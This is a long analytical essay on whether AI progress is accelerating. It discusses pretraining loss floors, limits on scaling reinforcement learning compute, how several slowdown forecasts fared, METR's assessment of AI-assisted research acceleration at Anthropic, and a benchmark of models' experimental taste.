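The size of the improvement depends heavily on where the floor is. If the floor were 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about a quarter of the reducible loss. If it were 0.6, the same step would remove almost half. In the Chinchilla calculation, each tenfold increase in compute removed 29%. At that rate, the step would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about seven with a floor of 0.3 and by about 80 with a floor of 0.6. The rate comes from different text and older models, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the floor.

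A floor also complicates the claim that each fall in loss now adds less ability. Pachocki expects the opposite near the floor, where smaller falls would bring larger gains in intelligence. His table of abilities can't confirm this, because the models with losses below 0.8 also had far more RL than GPT-4. Mowshowitz also points out that loss and mathematical ability could be correlated simply because everything improves over time. A proper test would apply the same later training to base models with different losses and compare the results. OpenAI has published no such experiment, so the question remains open.

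### A stall inside a faster trend

The ECI and the time horizon measure finished models, which combine the effects of pretraining, RL and inference compute. A total can speed up while one of its parts slows down. The following example is invented, with each contribution in index points a year:

| Period | Pretraining | RL and inference compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | 6 | 0 | 6 |
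| Pretraining stalls | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Pretraining recovers and RL slows | 7 | 7 | 14 |

In the second period, gains from pretraining slow to a sixth of their former rate, while the total growth rate more than doubles. In the third, both contributions change greatly, but the total still grows by 14 points a year. A statistical test on the total would detect the change between the first two periods but miss the next one, because the breaks in the two contributions cancel out.

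The hidden change matters as soon as one contribution ends. Suppose a threshold lies 14 points ahead and the gains from RL and inference compute stop. In the second period, progress would continue at only 1 point a year, so reaching the threshold would take 14 years. In the third period, it would take two years. Extrapolating the total, forecasters in both periods would have predicted one year, and they could not have distinguished the two situations with more data on the total.

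Real data show a similar mismatch. OpenAI's losses began to fall much faster in early 2026, but the ECI frontier stayed close to its existing line until at least 1 September. Slower gains from RL could have offset the better base models, as in the example. But the ECI frontier covers all developers, not just OpenAI, and the model that set its June record came from Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model on OpenAI's chart, came out after Epoch AI collected its data. No one has established how many ECI points a given fall in loss corresponds to.

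The contributions also depend on each other, so they don't simply add up. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, later training as giving it access to that knowledge, and the software around the model as letting it apply it. RL can only reinforce solutions that the pretrained model already finds occasionally. Pachocki says that GPT-4's skill at chain-of-thought reasoning motivated the work that led to reasoning models. Some of the 2024 gains that the previous analysis credits to RL therefore depended on pretraining that OpenAI had finished by early 2023.

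This delay makes it hard to judge a pretraining run by the scores of the first model built on it. GPT-4.5 never became the basis of a widely used reasoning model, so users saw what its pretraining achieved without the reasoning training that might have made the most use of it. The same delay could apply to the base models of 2026, in which case part of their effect on the ECI and the time horizon is still to come.

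## Is the faster growth a one-time gain from reinforcement learning?

Developers used very little compute on RL when they built the first reasoning models, so they could increase it much faster than their total training budgets. They can't keep doing so once RL takes up a large part of the budget. If the rapid increase in RL compute caused the acceleration, progress should then slow towards its old rate. Models would keep their gains, so a chart covering many years would show a drawn-out jump in level rather than a lasting change in slope.

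### The catch-up argument

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 unit for RL, and multiplies the RL compute by ten every four months. After eight months, RL uses as much compute as pretraining, but the total has only about doubled, from 101 units to 200. That is within the budget of a developer whose budget grows fourfold a year. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would raise the total to 1,100 units, 5.5 times as much, within four months. The table therefore assumes that from month eight the total grows fourfold a year and the developer splits it equally between pretraining and RL.

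| Month | Pretraining | RL | Total | Growth in RL over four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 10× |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10× |
| 12 | 159 | 159 | 318 | 1.6× |
| 16 | 252 | 252 | 504 | 1.6× |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1.6× |

A tenfold increase in RL compute takes four months before the catch-up and 20 months after it. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, RL's contribution to yearly progress falls by four fifths. The developer could give RL more than half of the budget, but raising its share from 50% to 90% would be a one-time increase in RL compute by a factor of only 1.8.

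The catch-up date is not very sensitive to RL's starting share. If RL began at 0.01 units instead of 1, it would catch up after 16 months instead of eight. RL catches up sooner in spending than in number of operations because it uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a processor's peak speed and RL 5 to 20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation, so spending in the example catches up about five weeks earlier.

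### Who predicted a slowdown?

Josh You made the argument in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* in May 2025. A chart from OpenAI indicated that o3 had used ten times as much RL compute as o1, which came out only four months earlier. OpenAI had published no absolute figures, so the article used DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were similar to o1's, for comparison. R1's RL phase had used an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations, about 20% of the compute that DeepSeek spent on pretraining the base model. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶ operations, at least about 170 times as much.

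Josh You calculated that RL compute would probably reach the frontier of total training compute by 2026 if the leading developers were near R1's level and kept multiplying their RL compute by ten every three to five months. It would then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. He also thought that a shortage of suitable problems could stop RL scaling earlier, or that better data and algorithms could keep progress fast after compute growth slowed. TechRepublic's headline, *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025), left out these reservations.

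The small starting point also supported a more optimistic forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that RL spending was still small at every company and that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI reported that the analyst Ege Erdil predicted an acceleration in 2025 partly for this reason. Under the catch-up argument, growth is fast at first and slows later, so a forecaster has to know how far the catch-up has gone.

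#### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord estimated how much more RL compute improves performance, using the two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's accuracy on the AIME math competition from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. In a later chart, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which fits this estimate.

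The returns are poor partly because a model gets little information from each RL attempt. In pretraining it learns from every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

While RL used little compute, scaling it up added little to the total cost of training. On Ord's illustrative figures, the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. But in July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4's RL compute had matched its pretraining compute, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point. He estimated that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply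 the total cost by about a million.

By Ord's rough conversion, that impossible increase would produce one improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. His earlier essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of the progress over the three generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to produce perhaps "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap. Further gains from compute would then have to come mainly from longer answers, which add to the cost each time the model is used.

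Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had read his slopes off a few points on charts from one company. Better methods can also steepen the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved RL procedure had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the procedure DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI doubled its slope in the same way, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

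Epoch AI also expects the cost of long answers to fall. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. These are good reasons to doubt Ord's exchange rate and the permanence of high running costs. But the budget limit remains, because a better procedure raises the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute without making the increase cheaper.

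#### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

A post on the forum LessWrong, written after METR's January 2026 update, gave the most specific dates for a slowdown. Its best guess was that growth in time horizons would start to slow in 2026 and return fully to the seven-month doubling time in 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, a level the old trend would take another two years to reach.

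*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a slowdown from total compute instead of RL's share of it. The paper combines a model of how horizons depend on compute with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. On this forecast, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. This slowdown could happen even if RL itself never reached a limit.

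### An S-curve for each technology

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied a similar idea to METR's data. They treat the time horizon as the product of a contribution from the base model and one from reasoning:

h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, and b and r are S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. The fitted constant γ₁ sets the scale, and γ₂ determines how much the horizon can grow through reasoning. If γ₂ were 9, fully developed reasoning would make the horizon ten times as long as the base model's. Once both curves level off, the horizon stays at γ₁ · (1 + γ₂) unless developers find another technology that multiplies it again.

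The product can keep growing quickly while one factor levels off, as long as the other grows fast enough to compensate. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for the product of several S-curves whose inflection points, the dates when they stop getting steeper, are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually declining rate, and levels off after the last inflection point. A nearly straight line on METR's logarithmic chart could therefore come from a few separate technologies, none of which grows exponentially for long.

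They fitted the model to data from 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They also fitted a single S-curve that doesn't separate the two contributions, and its inflection point was 6 June 2025. They present both as plausible alternatives to exponential growth, not as rigorous forecasts.

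The single S-curve has the lowest mean squared error in Ge and colleagues' comparison, at 27, compared with 204 for the product and 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the S-curve, as they acknowledge, because the S-curve is fitted to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. A mean squared error of 27 means a typical miss of about five minutes, which is small compared with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes but as large as GPT-4's entire horizon. The fit therefore depends mostly on a few models from 2025.

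#### Why early points barely constrain the ceiling

METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because early points leave the ceiling very uncertain. In this invented example, one column shows a time horizon that starts at one hour and quadruples every year with no ceiling. The other columns show S-curves with the same early growth but ceilings of 200 and 20 hours.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 200 hours | Ceiling of 20 hours |
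|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 48 | 15 |
| 4 | 256 | 112 | 19 |

At year 2, the curve with the lowest ceiling is close to its inflection point but still within a factor of two of the exponential. METR's intervals are often at least that wide. The 200-hour ceiling would not be detectable until a year or two later. A single new high can therefore raise the estimated ceiling a lot.

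Research on RL itself runs into the same difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a model's score R as an S-curve in RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute that brings half of the total gain, and B the steepness. A ceiling makes sense because accuracy can't exceed 100%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, without limit. Both fit the data with an average R² above 0.99, because the plateau usually appears only late in training. Extrapolations up to about twice the compute were highly reliable in math and less so in coding and planning. Doubling the compute covers less than a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so even good RL data are little help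 in predicting the effect of the next tenfold increase in compute.

### How have the predictions done?

| Forecast | Prediction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Reasoning progress may slow within about a year | No slowdown in the ECI by mid-2026 |
| Ord, November 2025 | One or two more jumps, then the end of cheap RL scaling | Overall progress continued; RL's share unknown |
| LessWrong post, early 2026 | Slower growth in 2026, seven-month doublings in 2027 | No slowdown in the ECI by mid-2026; 2027 not yet due |
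| Ge and colleagues, single S-curve | Inflection point in June 2025 | Failed |
| Ge and colleagues, product of S-curves | Levelling off after mid-2026 | Too low by February 2026; plateau hard to test |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | One-month tasks in 2033, not 2029 | Not yet due |

The ECI is the clearest check, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure the strongest models of 2026. In Epoch AI's published scores, the frontier gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after the one-year period that You described had ended.

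A slowdown that began very recently would be harder to see. If the frontier had followed Epoch AI's fitted line until the start of 2026 and then returned to the non-reasoning rate of about 6 points a year, it would have reached about 158.5 in June. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so a full return to the old rate in January is unlikely. But a slowdown to 10 points a year would have put the frontier at about 160, which is inside the interval. The data also can't rule out a slowdown that began in the summer.

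Time horizons also rose faster than expected in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster recalls predicting a frontier horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five. A commenter on the LessWrong post saw a return to the old slope after o3, but in METR's 80% horizons, whose accuracy is disputed.

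The evidence on Erdil's forecast of an acceleration in 2025 is mixed. On METR's old suite, the horizon doubled almost three times in the eleven months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, compared with just over twice in the thirteen months before o1. But the ECI frontier rose less in 2025 (12.4 points) than in 2024 (16.5 points), the year of the jump to reasoning models.

The single S-curve was wrong almost from the start. Its inflection point was in June 2025, when frontier horizons were around 100 minutes. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR's later correction lowered recent models' horizons by at most 20%, which would still leave 231 minutes.

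The product of S-curves came closer, but its forecast was still too low. It should follow METR's long-run trend until July 2026, and at that rate, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 162 minutes would grow to about three and a half hours by February. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours that month, or about seven without METR's public tasks. Refitting the curves with a higher ceiling would remove the discrepancy, which shows that the earlier data only weakly constrained the forecast. METR's November evaluations, which include much longer tasks, point to continued gains, but they are too soon after July to show whether a plateau is near.

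### Did new sources of progress replace RL?

Ord's prediction was only about RL, so continued growth in the ECI doesn't refute it. OpenAI's o3 used ten times the RL compute of o1 and scored 4.4 points higher. If each tenfold increase still added that much, the two more that Ord allowed for would add 8.8 points. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5 by 8.7 points in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol added another 2.4 in July, bringing the total gain to 11.1 points, more than those two increases would explain.

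Better pretraining is one possible explanation for the difference. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from RL and other later training. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, which fits the faster fall in its pretraining losses in 2026. Gains from pretraining might not last either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain.

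AI-assisted research may also explain the faster growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI-assisted research and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher who had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 now expects faster progress, partly because AI has become more useful for AI research.

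No developer has published enough about its RL compute to show whether gains from RL continued or whether they slowed and other gains replaced them. Either way, the forecasters who expected overall growth to slow by mid-2026 made the mistake of working out when one input would reach its limit and assuming that the others would not speed up.

The limit on total compute may also arrive later than they assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world total has grown, by taking a growing share of it. If a developer's compute grew tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the tenfold increase in RL that took 20 months in the example would take 12. Within a few years, however, the leading companies may hold so much of the world's compute that theirs can grow little faster than the total. Keeping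 up the pace would then require chip production and data-centre construction to grow faster, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

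## Did growth speed up again in late 2025?

METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier, and that AI help with research was probably the main reason. If METR is right, there was a second trend break after the one in 2024, at one company and with a different cause. The ECI, which covers the whole industry, doesn't show this second break, and most of the evidence for it isn't public.

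### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and on 5 November METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and on pretraining and RL efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

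The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic estimates it from both internal and public benchmarks, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. AECI also covers models that Anthropic has not released. In the passages that thezvi quotes, METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall estimate is less precise than that interval. METR thinks Anthropic's present pace on well-specified tasks is around twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The range is presumably wider because the index may be a poor guide to capability, which a confidence interval for the index doesn't account for. METR's team also disagreed about the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development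 Amid Slowdown Calls*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to the use of AI in research, though METR calls this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

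That share applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The causes that started the acceleration may therefore differ from those sustaining it now, and forecasters have to consider them separately when estimating how long the faster rate will last.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted material. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

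Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

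METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. AECI covers tasks with easily checked results, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

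### How AI help could bend a trend

Developers improve models in two main ways. They use more compute, and they do research that finds better methods and data. In a simplified model, the growth rate v of a capability index is

v = c + s · r

Here c is the contribution of growing compute in points a year, r is the contribution of research at its old speed, also in points a year, and s is the factor by which research has sped up. If compute grows no faster than before, s has to reach 2 + c/r to double v. So if compute and research used to contribute equally, research has to go three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

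The shape of the break depends on what happens to s. If AI tools raise s once and it then stays constant, the index changes slope. If each new model speeds up the research that produces the next one, s keeps rising and the trend curves upwards. If AI helps researchers use up a stock of easy improvements, s falls back to 1, leaving only a one-time jump in the index's level.

A new method also takes time to raise the index, because a developer must first train a model with it. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to later training. Researchers also need time to learn how to use a new tool. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so its help can hardly explain faster growth in October 2025, though it could in spring 2026. This fits METR's view that AI's contribution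 was smaller at the start.

#### Why faster coding isn't equally faster research

Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Even if all the code were good, research involves other work. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of their time coding, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 60 days of other work and 5 days of coding, so the researcher finishes about 1.5 times as many projects. If coding were instant, they would finish about 1.7 times as many.

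Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's original time-horizon paper, nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies a large effect. Using several standard economic models, he finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good as code written before 2025 and no wordier. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

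The argument depends on how strictly other work limits coding. If coding used to take half of the time and every result needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could at most double the number of results and the amount of code, so an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. Either researchers can replace some of their other work with code, for example by testing ideas they would once have rejected after some thought, or much of the extra code adds little. One commenter on Kwa's note favours the second explanation and describes testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

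Staff estimates of their own productivity are also hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and because a gain for one person doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company.

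A broader survey by METR (2026) shows how much a question's wording matters. Respondents estimated that AI tools increased their speed by a median factor of 3, but the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Someone can finish a task much faster without the task being worth much, especially if they would have skipped it before.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition, called serial labour acceleration. A company has a fourfold acceleration if its AI tools are worth as much to it as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic had reported a self-estimated uplift of about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research thought the true figure was very unlikely to be that high by this definition.

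Even if the uplift to labour were agreed, its effect on progress would still be uncertain, because experiments also need compute. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a labour uplift of about 40 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated that a true fourfold uplift would already make progress 1.75 times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, the exponent is about 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate and 0.40 on Greenblatt's. An uplift of 12 times, taken at face value, would then make progress 1.6 or 2.7 times as fast. Both results are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the polls are compatible with METR's conclusion but do little to narrow the range.

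### A slope change or a jump at Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos is a larger family of models than Opus, which until then had been the company's largest. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic fitted the AECI trend with a break at different models:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
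|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio of 4.3 rests largely on the rise from one model to another within two months, so it could reflect a level jump.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, made a jump look more likely. Anthropic extended the trend line from its earlier frontier models, which rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. If better research methods had sped up everything Anthropic made, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the line too. A simpler explanation would be that Mythos Preview was a larger model trained with more compute.

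At the time, Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises the Mythos system card, lists weaknesses in the measurement. Most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. A different reasonable choice of benchmarks could also have raised or lowered the score. Few models had results on both the internal and the public tests, so the link between the two sets was weak.

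Outside comparisons didn't settle the matter. Todd noted that external analysts placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, whereas on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader objected that both results came from the same Anthropic data, converted in different ways. The disagreement was therefore about how to convert the data to a common scale, and the external analysis added no new measurements.

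#### The unreleased models

By November, METR's chart included three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models can still argue that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate, but the unreleased models rule this out. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9.

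A rough calculation supports that conclusion. At the old rate, Anthropic would have gained 13.6 points in a year. Adding a one-time jump of 5.8 points gives 19.4, which is 1.4 times a normal year's gain. METR's estimate is 1.9 times, and the low end of its interval is 1.5, so a jump of that size is too small to explain the whole year's gain.

A jump combined with a smaller slope change is harder to rule out. When dprkay refitted the points from METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio is 1.69 if the slope changes ten weeks after the jump, which allows time for Mythos to affect research. Both fits match the data well, but dprkay chose their form after seeing the chart.

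In dprkay's charts, the recent slope for the Opus models without Mythos is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so at least one slope must change. A likely reason for the steeper Opus slope is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The Opus models could then be catching up with a jump that Mythos had already made, which would make their recent slope temporary.

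dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, but that the figure for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5. The commenter also considers it possible that the error bars are wide enough for the bend to be noise. METR's public chart can't decide between a steady 1.9 and a jump with a slope of about 1.65, and the redacted evidence may or may not do so.

### Why the industry-wide index shows no second break

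The frontier on Epoch AI's index kept its pace of almost 15 points a year until June 2026, but faster growth at one company may not show up in an industry-wide frontier. If the leader gains 14 points a year and a rival 7 points behind gains 28, the rival needs six months to catch up, and until then the frontier rises at the leader's rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point to take the record in June, so an acceleration at Anthropic would only recently have begun to affect the frontier. Epoch AI also scores only models it can get results for, and its September data don't include Anthropic's unreleased models.

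A breakdown by company, using scores that Epoch AI has published, gives some support to METR:

| Company | Period | Gain in points | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 to August 2025) | 7.3 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2025 to July 2026) | 11.1 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | 9.2 | 14 |
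| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5 (February 2025 to June 2026) | 23.3 | 18 |

OpenAI's rate barely changed, while Anthropic's rose. If Anthropic kept to its earlier rate until October 2025, it must have gained about 22 points a year after that, 1.6 times the earlier rate. But each rate is based on the scores of only two models, which could be wrong by several points, and the last row includes the move to a larger kind of model.

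#### Did reasoning training reach Anthropic late?

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their rate of capability growth once, about a year apart. OpenAI's speed-up came with its reasoning models. On this reading, Anthropic's may be the same effect, occurring later because Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning (RL) after OpenAI did. The rapid growth would then end when RL takes up a large share of Anthropic's compute, regardless of how much AI contributes to research.

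OpenAI's steady rate since 2025 is evidence that AI help alone did not cause Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI help were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI should have sped up again too. METR's caveat about slow early growth at Anthropic also supports this, as does its view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named a favourite explanation, which METR's public version redacts and describes only as a "non-AI factor".

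The finding about compute doesn't fully answer nostalgebraist, because a developer can move compute from pretraining to RL without increasing its total any faster. METR had compute figures for many separate domains and could presumably have noticed such a shift, but the public version doesn't include those figures.

The timing is evidence against the late-RL explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, eight months before the break. A late expansion of RL could still explain the gap, because the first reasoning model may not have used much RL. But it less easily explains why growth stayed fast after Anthropic had caught up. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the ECI in June 2026, and the models Anthropic finished between July and October strengthened the evidence for a steeper slope.

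Both explanations can be partly true. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI-assisted research could have become the main cause during 2026 as the tools improved. OpenAI's pretraining losses started to fall much faster in early 2026, so its ECI scores may not yet fully reflect what changed.

### A break in research skill

If AI is speeding up research, tests of research skill should show when models became good enough to help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental taste, which it defines as the ability to design useful experiments and interpret the results. It uses eight new research problems on topics such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposes experiments, and a separate coding model carries them out and reports back. The coding model is the same in every run, so differences in programming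 skill don't affect the result.

Each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions, with at least two on each, and used the best attempt as the baseline. They then calculated a compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. A model that reaches the score in 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2.

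Twenty models from 2023 to 2026 were tested six times on each problem. The multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The fitted break is at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3, though the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

The acceleration disappears when Jaffe and Sherburn compare final scores and ignore how much compute each model used. By this measure, performance relative to the expert doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two results are compatible because scores usually rise more slowly as a run goes on, so a small gain in the final score can mean a large gain in the multiplier. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of the final score after 10 hours and needs 30 more for the rest. A model that takes all 40 hours to reach the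 90% mark has a multiplier of 0.25. A model that matches the expert's final score in 40 hours scores only a ninth higher, but its multiplier is 1, four times as large.

The early part of the trend is also less certain than the later part. The multiplier can't rank models that finish below the expert's first submission. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measured weak models against GPT-4 and strong ones against Claude Opus 5 or the experts, then linked the three scales. An error in linking them would change the slope between old and new models.

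Still, the trend helps to date AI's contribution. If the multiplier doubled every three months to reach 2.3 in September 2026, it was about 0.3 in December 2025. The best models of that time would have needed roughly three times as much compute as an expert to get the same result. Their judgement about experiments could hardly have started an acceleration in October 2025, although their coding could have contributed. By autumn 2026, models may have been good enough to help with both.

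Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress from assumptions about automated research. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that taste on eight problems with quick feedback carries over to research at the leading companies and that the fast trend continues.

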